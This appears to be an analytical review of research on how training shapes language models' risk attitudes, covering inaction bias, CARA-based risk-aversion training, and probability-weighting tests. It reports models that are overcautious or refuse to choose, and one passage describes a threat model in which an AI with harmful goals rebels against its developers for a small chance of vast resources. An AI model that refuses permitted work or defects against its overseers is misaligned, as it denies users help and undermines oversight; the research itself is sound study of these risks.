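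The conversational model may still have been able to calculate but stopped doing so before answering. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't control whether the model explained its choice before or after making it. If a model wrote "A" and then did the arithmetic, the arithmetic couldn't have influenced its choice. Retesting the checkpoints with the calculation before the letter would show whether SFT changed the model's attitude to risk or only its habit of working things out. The researchers tested no base model, so their results don't rule out pretraining as the source of the effect.

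### A bias towards doing nothing

Some evidence suggests that turning a model into a chatbot makes it more passive. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans 22 realistic dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. In later experiments, most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* puts this bias toward "no" at 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points for four models and 4.6 points for people.

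*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version trained further as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not.

Centaur is the more informative comparison. It had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause the biases, and the content of the chatbot's training probably matters. The base model's results are harder to interpret because a model that answered yes or no at random would show neither bias. Cheung and colleagues describe their result as "some evidence" that fine-tuning for chatbot use induces the biases. Maier, one of the researchers, blames efforts to match what the company and its users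 considered good behaviour. That fits the explanation that raters punish visible harm, but the comparison covers everything that turned the base model into a chatbot, so it can't isolate the raters' effect.

Preferring inaction is also different from overweighting a rare loss, and the two can have opposite effects. An agent that prefers to do nothing will leave the old files alone, which looks like excessive caution. In the $100 gamble, doing nothing means keeping the risk, so the same agent would be less willing to pay the $3.

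The tendency to say "no" can make a model look more or less averse to risk, depending on the question. Suppose a model says "no" 60% of the time, whatever the question. It will seem willing to pay to remove the gamble 40% of the time if asked whether it would pay, but 60% of the time if asked whether it would keep the gamble. A training stage that only made "no" more common could therefore be mistaken for one that changed the model's attitude to risk. An experimenter can prevent this by asking both questions at every checkpoint and, in half of the trials, making the safe option the one that requires no action.

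### Swapping the examples between base models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and SFT by training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while Flan contains more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which produced 12 models. Models should have similar biases to others trained on the same set if the biases come from the examples, and to others built on the same base if the biases come from pretraining.

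The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with an element that tends to bias people. They then used several measures to check whether grouping the models by base model or by training examples better matched the pattern of scores. One measure, the silhouette score, is close to 1 when groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for base model and 0.028 for training examples. Six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped mainly by base model.

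Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining and that SFT only modifies them. But a score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap considerably. The pattern also covers 32 biases, including stereotyping and hindsight, and may not hold for any particular one. Two of the biases are closely related to this subject: loss aversion and the certainty effect, which is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one of higher value. Their average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive values match the human bias, differ in direction.

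| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Loss aversion appears to depend more on the training examples than on the base model. Switching from Flan to Tulu-2 raises the average score by about 0.24, while switching the base model changes it by only about 0.02. All six models trained on Tulu-2 also scored higher than all six trained on Flan. If the examples made no difference, a split this clean would occur in 2 of the 924 ways of dividing 12 models into two sets of six. Across 32 independent biases, the chance of at least one such split would be about 7%, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

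The certainty effect seems to depend on the base model, with higher scores for T5, but repeated runs vary too much to be sure. Three runs of OLMo trained on Tulu-2, differing only in random seed, scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16. With only one run of each kind of model, an experimenter could have reached almost any conclusion. Differences between two published checkpoints may also come from the random seed, since developers usually release only one run of each stage.

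There is also reason to doubt the loss-aversion result. To save computing power, the researchers trained a set of added weights instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original OLMo assistant, whose developers trained the whole model on Tulu-2, had a loss-aversion score of −0.02, while the researchers' own versions averaged 0.19. Tulu-2 therefore doesn't reliably make OLMo loss-averse, even if it did in this experiment.

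Neither bias test measures how much weight a model gives to a 1% chance of loss, and the 12 models had no preference training. An experimenter could extend the design by replacing the bias tests with gambles at stated odds and adding preference training on two sets of judgements, one from raters told to penalise needless refusals and one from raters without that instruction.

### What a null result can rule out

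If a model's choices are the same before and after DPO, 256 answers per question are enough to rule out a change of more than about 9 percentage points in how often the model pays at a given price. A smaller change is still possible and could matter for a model that makes millions of decisions.

The result also applies only to the data that the developer used. Preference judgements about poetry and computer code include few choices between acting and refusing, so they give raters little chance to teach excessive caution. Finding no effect after such training therefore doesn't test whether raters can cause it. DPO can change attitudes to risk when the data are about risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) used both SFT and DPO to fit models to chosen risk preferences, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also deliberately trained a risk attitude. But showing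 that a training stage can produce the effect doesn't show that it did so in a particular commercial model.

Training may also cause two changes that cancel out. If preference training makes an agent treat harm as twice as bad but halves its estimate of the probability of harm, the agent will refuse the same tasks as before. To detect both changes, researchers could offer the agent gambles with stated probabilities, which would show how bad it considers harm, and separately ask it to estimate the probability of harm.

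The larger Olmo-3 reasoning model had already reached the maximum decisiveness of 1,000 after SFT, so its score couldn't rise further. The unchanged values after DPO and RLVR therefore don't show that those stages had no effect on consistency. Harder gambles, on which the model still made some mistakes after SFT, would be a better test.

A null result for a base model is the easiest to misread, because the model might have learned people's overweighting of small chances of loss but answer too erratically for anyone to measure it. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish this kind of latent bias, acquired in pretraining, from the observed bias in a model's answers. If SFT then made the answers consistent, the bias would become visible, and an experimenter who compared the two checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the SFT examples had created it. To check, the experimenter can train the same base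 model on examples that teach it to answer questions but never mention money, danger or chance. If the bias still appears, the examples can't have taught it directly, and pretraining becomes the more likely source.

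## Training a risk attitude on purpose

Comparing finished models can't show what made some of them cautious, because they differ in too many ways. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured how 50 models respond to risk and found that those placed higher in a public ranking of model safety tended to be more cautious. But on two of the tasks, the ranking explained only 8 or 9% of the variation.

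An experimenter has more control when working with a single model. They can leave one copy unchanged, train another on chosen examples, and give both the same gambles. Since the copies started out identical, any difference too large to be chance must come from the extra training. A third copy, trained for just as long on material unrelated to risk, shows whether the content of the examples mattered or any further training would have had the same effect.

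This kind of experiment shows what training can do to a model's risk attitude, but not what it did to a model already in use. To apply the result to that model, an experimenter would need to know that its developer used similar examples in similar amounts.

### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

The first version of the same paper, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), described an early experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model with little previous safety training, on roughly 180 questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, each with a good and a bad answer. When they asked the tuned model whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, its answer was "risk-averse" about 98% of the time.

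The 98% figure is how often the model described itself that way, not how often it turned down a gamble. Copies tuned only on harmlessness or only on helpfulness nearly always called themselves risk-neutral. The 2025 version used a different Mistral model and a reworded question. There, every tuned copy called itself risk-averse every time, so the self-descriptions evidently depend on more than the training examples.

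The models' choices are better evidence. The table compares Mistral before and after tuning on all three values.

| Task | Before | After | Choice with the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake up to $10 at even odds of doubling or losing it (2024) | $6.98 | $1.82 | None, all stakes are equal |
| Stake up to $10 with a 67% chance of losing it (2025) | $5.65 | $1.05 | $10 |
| Choose one of six gambles, from safest (1) to riskiest (6) (2025) | 4.05 | 2 | 5 or 6 |
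| Divide money between a bond (0) and a share fund (10) (2025) | 5.84 | 3.49 | 10 |

In the 2024 bet, a smaller stake cost the model nothing on average. The 2025 bet is more informative because it offered a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake, so each dollar staked gained 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = $0.155 on average. By staking $1.05 instead of $5.65, the tuned model gave up about 71 cents on average. But it may have misread the winnings as including the returned stake, in which case each dollar staked would lose 17.5 cents on average and the best stake would be zero. The prompt asked only for the amount, so we can't tell from the answers which reading the model used.

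None of these gambles had a small chance of loss. The main one had even odds in 2024 and a 67% chance of loss in 2025, so the experiment shows risk aversion, not an overweighting of small probabilities. A model that had learned only human-like probability weighting would have had more reason to take the 2025 bet. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values of γ, the 33% chance of winning gets a weight of about 0.33, but the 67% chance of losing gets only 0.57. If money counts at face value, this raises the apparent gain per dollar staked from 15.5 cents to about 27.

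Instructions didn't easily reverse the caution. In the 2025 version, the researchers told each model what attitude to adopt before it placed the 67/33 bet:

| Model | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | $8.16 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Tuned on harmlessness | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
| Tuned on all three values | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ouyang and colleagues interpret the last row as a lasting bias towards caution, but the model may instead have stopped responding to instructions about risk. When it divided money between the bond and the fund, it put 3.92 out of 10 in the fund when told to be risk-loving and 3.61 when told to be risk-averse. The copy tuned on harmlessness did follow the instructions, and it staked more than the untuned model when told to be risk-loving.

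Other results also suggest that the tuning made the model less capable. Its score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%, although its score on an intelligence test barely changed. The researchers also had it read company earnings calls and predict changes in investment on a scale from −1 to 1, and its average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001. They interpreted this as excessive caution. But a forecast of "no change" and a reply that the text contained no information both counted as zero, so a model that could no longer extract anything from the calls would also have averaged close to zero.

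The researchers repeated the tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. Across these four models and Mistral, a 10% rise in the score for ethical answers was associated with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk-taking, depending on the task. With only five models, this estimate depends heavily on Mistral, whose ethics score rose most. GPT-4o already gave the approved answer to more than 90% of the ethical questions, and neither its ethics score nor its risk-taking changed much.

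It is unclear why examples about honesty would make a model avoid bets. Ouyang and colleagues checked that the examples about helpfulness and honesty never mentioned risk. In the 2024 version of their paper, they suggested that the reward function used in training might favour safe actions. But the later version describes the method as supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward function, so a reward function can't explain the result. For the same reason, the experiment didn't test whether raters teach caution through preference training.

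Ge and colleagues found that commercial reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value when they knew the odds. These models are heavily trained, so they should avoid most gambles if ordinary training in good behaviour always had such a large effect. Either their later training removed the caution, or 180 examples affect a small, lightly trained model in a way that a developer's much larger and more varied set does not.

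### A precise target for risk aversion

An experimenter who trains a model to be "cautious" can't say whether the result is too cautious without first specifying the right amount. Two 2026 projects do this with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which a gain or loss of x dollars has the utility

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

The number α sets the strength of the aversion, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble X, the sure amount that it values equally, is

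CE(X) = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* works through an even chance of $100 or nothing at α = 0.01. The average of e^(−αX) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, and −100 × ln(0.684) is about $38. The agent would therefore take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

The aversion is "constant" because it doesn't depend on what the agent already owns. Extra wealth of W multiplies every utility by the same number, e^(−αW), so the ranking of the options doesn't change. This makes the target convenient for training, since the experimenter can determine the right answer without knowing the agent's other resources.

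A CARA agent gives every outcome a decision weight equal to its probability, so it never overweights a small chance. All its caution comes from how it values money. It can still pay far more than the expected loss to avoid a risk, as the table shows for a 1% chance of losing each of three amounts. The last column uses the human weighting curve for losses (γ = 0.69) and counts money at face value.

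| Possible loss | Expected loss | Premium, α = 0.01 | Premium, α = 0.10 | Premium, human weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.17 | $0.40 |
| $100 | $1.00 | $1.70 | $53.99 | $3.97 |
| $1,000 | $10.00 | $539.93 | $953.95 | $39.67 |

At α = 0.01, the agent would refuse to pay $3 to avoid the 1% chance of losing $100. But as the stakes grow, the premium it would pay rises from about the expected loss to 54 times the expected loss, while the human weighting curve gives a premium of about four times the expected loss in every row. Raising the stakes can therefore distinguish this kind of risk aversion from a distorted probability, although it couldn't when the value of money followed a power curve.

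The same formula limits how much the agent will give up for a chance at a large prize. It would prefer a sure $70 to a coin flip for any prize, however large. Such extreme caution at high stakes is usually an objection to expected-utility theory, but producing it is the purpose of the training in the 2026 projects.

### From small stakes to astronomical ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) propose risk aversion as a failsafe in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. An AI system with harmful goals might rebel against its developers if it thought a small chance of enormous resources was worth the risk. A sufficiently risk-averse system would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating. Developers can feasibly train it only on small gambles, so the researchers tested whether the caution it learns from them carries over to enormous stakes.

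Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then had it choose, at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, between a safer option called "cooperate" and a riskier one with a higher expected value.

| Method | What it does | Chose "cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| SFT | Trains on worked answers that follow CARA | About 70% |
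| Tie training | Does the same, but some questions have two or more equally good answers | About 70% |
| DPO | Trains on pairs that prefer the CARA answer to the one with the highest expected value | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs, without retraining it | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They consider the transfer substantial but too inconsistent to serve as a failsafe, because even the best versions chose the risky option about 30% of the time.

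*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* ranked the methods differently. On its held-out questions, DPO generally matched the chosen risk attitude more accurately than SFT, for targets that included CARA and prospect theory. This is a different test from astronomical stakes, so DPO may fit a target more closely than SFT but generalize less well to such stakes.

The DPO pairs also never marked an answer as too cautious. The rejected answer was always the bolder one, so the comparisons only trained the model to be more cautious. Ordinary preference training could produce the same one-sided data if raters only notice recklessness. The problem is avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that scored properly risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious reasoning, with 99.6% accuracy. But judging the right amount of caution is easier than producing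 it, and a model trained against such scores might still be too cautious or too bold.

### Describing a character instead of showing choices

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tries to instil the same attitude without showing the model any answers to gambles like those in the tests. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 statements about the kind of agent the model should be. The constitution specified CARA with α = 0.01 and told the model to write out the calculation before choosing. The paper also warns that the agent should never refuse "a plainly good bet just to eliminate a tiny chance of loss".

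Training used two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about subjects such as personal finance and responding to computer failures. None of the questions was a choice between two options with numerical probabilities. The teacher, which had the constitution in its prompt, assigned probabilities to each part of the student's answers. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learned to behave as though it had read the constitution.

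The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The Gemma students nearly matched their teachers in caution, while the Qwen students improved early and then levelled off. The Gemma students changed little until they had trained on about two million tokens (pieces of text), then quickly became cautious, so an experimenter who stopped earlier would have concluded that the training had no effect.

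The best Qwen students also stayed cautious when the researchers hid the gamble inside a longer task, required an action through a tool, replaced the numbers with words or removed the list of options. On average across these four changes, they matched the target's choices in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. Without a list of options, the directly trained models often repeated the format of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble. A deployed model's caution may also depend on the format of its training, so a test that uses only lists of gambles could miss or exaggerate that caution.

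In the Gemma models, the caution spread strongly to decisions about computing time and more weakly to decisions about a user's money or saving lives. The weaker effect on money may be partly intentional, because under the constitution the model should follow the user's attitude to risk. An agent trained this way could be careful with its own budget without being too careful with someone else's files.

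To see which changes came from the content of the constitution, the researchers trained other copies to be risk-neutral, to be risk-seeking, or to take on the character of a small-town mineral curator who never mentions risk. The risk-averse Qwen students expressed less consistent preferences than before, but consistency fell about as much in the control models, including the curator, so the training method was probably responsible. All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, so anyone who adds risk aversion on purpose would need to check for such side effects.

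The constitution treats α as a setting developers can change. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lets users adjust a risk level, but that level determines how strongly training focuses on the model's worst-scoring responses, not how the model chooses between gambles.

### Testing for caution that nobody asked for

How often a model chooses "cooperate" can't show whether it has become too cautious. At medium, high and astronomical stakes, the questions include options that are too risky for the target but none that are too safe. An agent with α = 0.10 would therefore get every question right, even though it would pay $53.99 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100.

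An agent with the target risk attitude accepts good bets with a small chance of loss. Offered a 99% chance of winning $100 and a 1% chance of losing $100, an agent with α = 0.01 values the bet at about $94, close to its expected value of $98. A model that refused this bet would have learned more caution than the training was meant to teach. Such a refusal is the kind of evidence needed to show that training can accidentally cause over-caution.

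This holds only while the possible loss is small. With a 1% chance of loss, an agent using the formula rejects every bet that could lose more than about $460, however large the prize. If the agent bears the loss itself, it even refuses to clear the old files, which saves $5 but has a 1% chance of costing $200. For a $5 benefit at those odds, it accepts a possible loss of up to about $176, compared with $495 for an agent that follows expected value.

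At the stakes used in testing, the target can be extreme. One medium-stakes question offers a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a $70,000 loss otherwise in both cases. The first option is worth $14,280 on average and the second $678,800. Under the target, the first option is correct because the utility of a $70,000 loss is so negative that only its probability matters, and that probability is 14% for the first option and 22% for the second. Here the formula conflicts with the warning against timidity, because a model that follows the formula will look timid by any ordinary standard.

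The benchmark has a separate set of questions for detecting too much caution. Each includes a "steal" option, which an agent with α = 0.10 would choose but the target would not. One published example shows why the results need careful reading:

| Option | Outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the target | 82% chance of $749, otherwise nothing | $614 |
| "Steal" | 45% chance of $1,810, 35% chance of $2,430, 6% chance of $10.50, otherwise nothing | About $1,670 |

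The extremely cautious agent chooses "steal" because it has the lower chance of paying nothing, 14% instead of 18%. An agent that follows expected value also chooses "steal", so a wrong answer could come from too much caution or from none. The question also involves no loss. An experimenter who wants to detect over-caution should use questions on which the risk-neutral agent and the target agree and the over-cautious agent differs.

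A second test uses gambles close to the target's point of indifference, where taking the gamble is the correct choice. The student trained from Gemma-4-31B was over-cautious on every question. It had also stopped calculating before it answered, although its constitution required it to write out the full calculation. It seems to have learned risk aversion without the arithmetic that was supposed to limit it.

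Near the point of indifference, a student that is slightly too cautious can answer wrong every time. An agent with α = 0.011 instead of the target's 0.01 values an even chance of $100 at $36.89, so it would take a sure $37 where the target would gamble. These answers show that the student is too cautious, but not by how much. The constitution's examples include a much easier choice, between a sure $5 and a 75% chance of $600. The target values that gamble at about $138, so a student that still took the $5 would be far too cautious.

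## Testing whether it is a general bias in handling probabilities

A model that pays $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 may be distorting small probabilities of every kind, or making errors whenever it combines a probability with an amount of money, rather than treating losses differently. If so, it should overvalue a 1% chance of winning $100 by about as much. It should also undervalue a 99% chance of winning, because it gives too much weight to the remaining 1%. If the error is in the calculation, it should also appear in a riskless mirror, a task that has the same numbers and arithmetic as a gamble but a certain payoff.

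The table shows the average price different models would pay to avoid a chance of losing $100, or to get a chance of winning it. The distorted prices are calculated with a γ of 0.69 for both gains and losses, and with every dollar gained or lost counted equally.

| The model | 1% loss | 99% loss | 1% gain | 99% gain | Mirror of the 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | $1.00 | $99.00 | $1.00 | $99.00 | $1.00 |
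| Distorts probabilities only when there is a risk | $3.97 | $94.51 | $3.97 | $94.51 | $1.00 |
| Makes the same distortion in any such calculation | $3.97 | $94.51 | $3.97 | $94.51 | $3.97 |
| Treats a $100 loss as if it were $300 | $3.00 | $297.00 | $1.00 | $99.00 | $1.00 |
| Follows expected value but names a random price 10% of the time | $5.90 | $94.10 | $5.90 | $94.10 | $5.90 |

A special dislike of losses is easy to recognise, because the model still prices gains correctly. Random answers are harder to rule out, because they produce almost the same averages as a general distortion even when the model doesn't distort probabilities.

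### Noise that looks like a distortion

Suppose the experimenter asks for a price between $0 and $100. Nine times out of ten, the model answers with the expected loss. Otherwise it picks a number at random, and those numbers average $50. If p is the chance of losing $100, then

mean price = 0.9 × p × $100 + 0.1 × $50

This gives $5.90 at 1%, $50 at 50% and $94.10 at 99%. The errors don't cancel near the ends of the scale because, when the right answer is $1, a wrong answer can be at most $1 too low but up to $99 too high. Fitting the usual weighting function to the $5.90 gives a γ of about 0.59, a stronger distortion than the human median of 0.69.

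The median price is still $1, so reporting medians alongside means exposes this kind of noise. Changing the scale also helps, because a real decision weight should not depend on the highest price allowed. On a scale from $0 to $10, the same model's mean price falls to $1.40. The price at even odds provides a third check, since noise gives the correct $50 and a weighting function with a γ of 0.59 gives about $41.

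Random error distorts choices less than it distorts stated prices. If a model is willing to pay up to $1 but answers at random a tenth of the time, it will pay 95% of the time when the price is below $1 and 5% of the time when it is above, so its switching point is still $1.

Current models differ widely in how consistently they choose. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each question 50 times. They estimated the sure amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. The estimate had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5's estimate also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the questions came together or in separate conversations,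 while the other three models' estimates didn't shift. An experimenter who compared average valuations of a 1% risk could therefore mistake what was mostly inconsistency in one of these models for a bias.

### Doubt about the calculation

A model could also give the same inflated price every time because it doesn't fully trust its own calculation. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber use the term cognitive uncertainty for people's awareness that their answer to a difficult question may be wrong. In their account, someone who is unsure how to value a gamble moves the answer towards a default, such as the middle of the range. If the calculation gets a weight of 0.9 and a default of 50% gets the rest, a 1% chance is treated as

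0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

The average price is again $5.90, but now the median is $5.90 too. An experimenter who records only the average can't tell this steady adjustment from occasional random answers.

If cognitive uncertainty causes the distortion, the distortion should grow as the calculation gets harder. An experimenter can make the calculation harder by replacing a 1% chance of losing $100 with a 1.3% chance of losing $87.40, or easier by giving the model a calculator. A dislike of risk shouldn't depend on whether the numbers are round. Asking the model how sure it is of its price is a weaker test, because many models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

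The default can also be changed. Someone who knows only that a ball is either red or blue might start from 50%, but with ten possible colours they would naturally start from 10%. With the same weight of 0.1 on the default, the price of avoiding a 1% chance of loss would fall from $5.90 to $1.90, even though the odds and the money stayed the same.

### Gambles without the risk

In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether people misprice gambles even when nothing is uncertain. According to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), participants saw sets of 100 boxes. A known number of boxes each held a $25 gain, or in other rounds a $25 loss, and the rest were empty. In the lottery condition, one randomly chosen box determined the payoff. In the mirror condition, the payoff was the average of all 100 boxes. If ten boxes held a $25 loss, the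 lottery carried a 10% chance of losing $25, while the mirror was a certain loss of $2.50.

Prices in the lottery followed what economists call the fourfold pattern. People paid too much to get unlikely gains or avoid unlikely losses, and too little to get likely gains or avoid likely losses. Prices in the mirror followed the same pattern, even though attitudes to risk should have no effect there. Oprea concluded that the pattern arises because the valuation is difficult, which leads people to rely on rough rules.

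Banki and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion. They argue that participants misunderstood the mirror and priced it as a lottery, probably because they had seen similar tasks before. If so, the mirror would have measured the attitudes to risk it was supposed to exclude.

Language models could have the same misunderstanding, since their training text contains many descriptions of ordinary gambles and few of mirrors. But it is easier to detect in a model, because the experimenter can ask in a separate conversation exactly how much the mirror will cost. A model that answers $2.50 and still pays $5 to avoid it has understood the rules, so its overpayment has another cause.

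Horton and colleagues ran a version of the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model. They tested both the lottery and the mirror, with gains and losses, at 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each model answered without a persona and with prompts describing it as very bad at maths, average at maths or a mathematical genius. Ten runs of each combination produced 15,200 prices. The researchers call the results "suggestive evidence" for Oprea's interpretation.

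The experiments simulated people in order to learn about them, which limits what the results reveal about the models. If complexity causes the pattern, agents described as bad at maths should show it more strongly. But a model given that description may still be able to do the sum and only be imitating someone who makes mistakes. The runs without a persona are better evidence of a model's own behaviour. All five models are also several generations old, and the lowest probability tested was 5%.

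In the $100 example, the mirror has 100 boxes, one of which holds a $100 loss, and the model owes the average of $1 with certainty. Suppose a model pays up to $4 to avoid the gamble and up to $2.50 to avoid the mirror. It overpays by $3 for the gamble and $1.50 for the mirror, so errors in calculation can account for about half the excess for the gamble. The rest depends on the presence of risk. If the model overpays only for the gamble, a general fault in calculation can't be the cause.

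### Prices at 1% and 99%

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 gambles suit this question because they include both gains and losses, with chances from 1% to 99%. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o priced nearly all of them at their expected value. The expected loss is $2 for a 1% chance of losing $200 and $4 for a 1% chance of losing $400. The median human answers were $3 and $14.

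This result is direct evidence against a general bias in how GPT-4o handles probabilities. The model probably wasn't recalling the famous original study, because then it would have given the same prices as the human participants. But GPT-4o is an old model, and asking it to price a simple gamble encourages it to multiply the payoff by its probability. Models' prices and choices often disagree, so GPT-4o might still have overweighted the same chances when choosing between two options.

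Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models with an even chance of winning 20 tokens, a gamble worth 10 on average. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers count 9.49 as risk-neutral, presumably because the sure amounts came in whole tokens. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. Under the human weighting curve for gains, with a γ of 0.61, the gamble would be worth about 8.4.

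The newer GPT models therefore show no sign of that distortion at 50%. Not every model moved towards expected value, since Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. But results at a single probability can't show whether a model's choices reflect its decision weights or the way it values tokens, and Mikaelson and colleagues leave very unlikely outcomes to later work.

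### A model trained only on arithmetic

A general distortion could come from experience with numbers, without any text about people's fears or gambling habits. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with realistic probabilities and values. Using the model's internal representations of gambles, they predicted which ones people would choose better than many established psychological models did.

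The result makes it plausible that practice with everyday numbers produces patterns that resemble those in human choices. If so, the distortion should affect gains, losses and mirrors alike, because all three involve the same arithmetic. But the researchers used data on human choices to learn how the model's representations relate to decisions. The arithmetic model didn't make those decisions itself, so the result doesn't show that a model trained this way would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100.

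### The same odds in different stories

If a fixed distortion of probabilities explained a model's choices, the model should choose the same way in any scenario with the same odds and payoffs. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Every scenario offered a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options were worth 0.5 points on average. The scenarios described the points either as gains or as a way to prevent or recover from a loss.

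| Scenario | Chose the certain option, gain wording | Chose the certain option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The loss wording made the models take much more risk in the championship game and much less in the career change. The numbers stayed the same throughout, so no single weighting curve can explain both effects, even with a separate curve for losses.

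Some of the variation may be sensible, because Payne's options are equal in points but not in their value to the coach. In the gain version of the championship, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so preventing the other side from scoring another half a point is almost worthless. A coach who cared only about winning would treat the two situations differently without any bias about probabilities.

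Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation, and the effect of the wording disappeared. When allowed to call the options equally good, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. Payne concludes that the models reason perfectly about symbols and acquire human biases from language.

But the mathematical prompt defined the value of each change as its size in points and asked for the action with the highest expected value, which in effect told the models to be risk-neutral. So although the result is good evidence that they could do the arithmetic, we can learn little from it about their attitude to risk when left to choose. A fairer comparison would remove the story without giving a decision rule. When the prompt required a single answer, both models chose the certain option in every valid run, which was harmless because the options had equal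 expected value.

The equal expected values are also a problem in the stories. According to Payne, o3 calculated the expected values in around 85% of the military scenarios, yet its choices still varied with the wording. Since the options were equal in expected value, any small consideration in the story could decide its choice. The lowest probability was 25%, and the experiment did not test whether a model would give up expected value to avoid a rare loss.

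The story around a gamble may affect some newer models less. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol treated scenarios as purely numerical gambles and gave surprisingly little weight to what was at stake or to legal and moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 responded more to the setting. An experimenter who finds overweighting in a bare gamble should therefore repeat the test in several realistic settings before calling the bias general.

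### Odds learned from outcomes

Agents often learn about risks from past outcomes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and human participants choose between the same two options for 100 rounds. They weren't told the odds, but after each round they learned what both options would have paid. In two of the tasks, one option always paid zero and the other had a rare large outcome. The ranges below cover two ways of showing the models their past results.

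| Risky option | Expected value | Gemini chose it | GPT chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of gaining 1 point, 10% chance of losing 10 | −0.1 | 74–85% | 82–90% | 71% |
| 90% chance of losing 1 point, 10% chance of gaining 10 | +0.1 | 14–16% | 33–49% | 28% |

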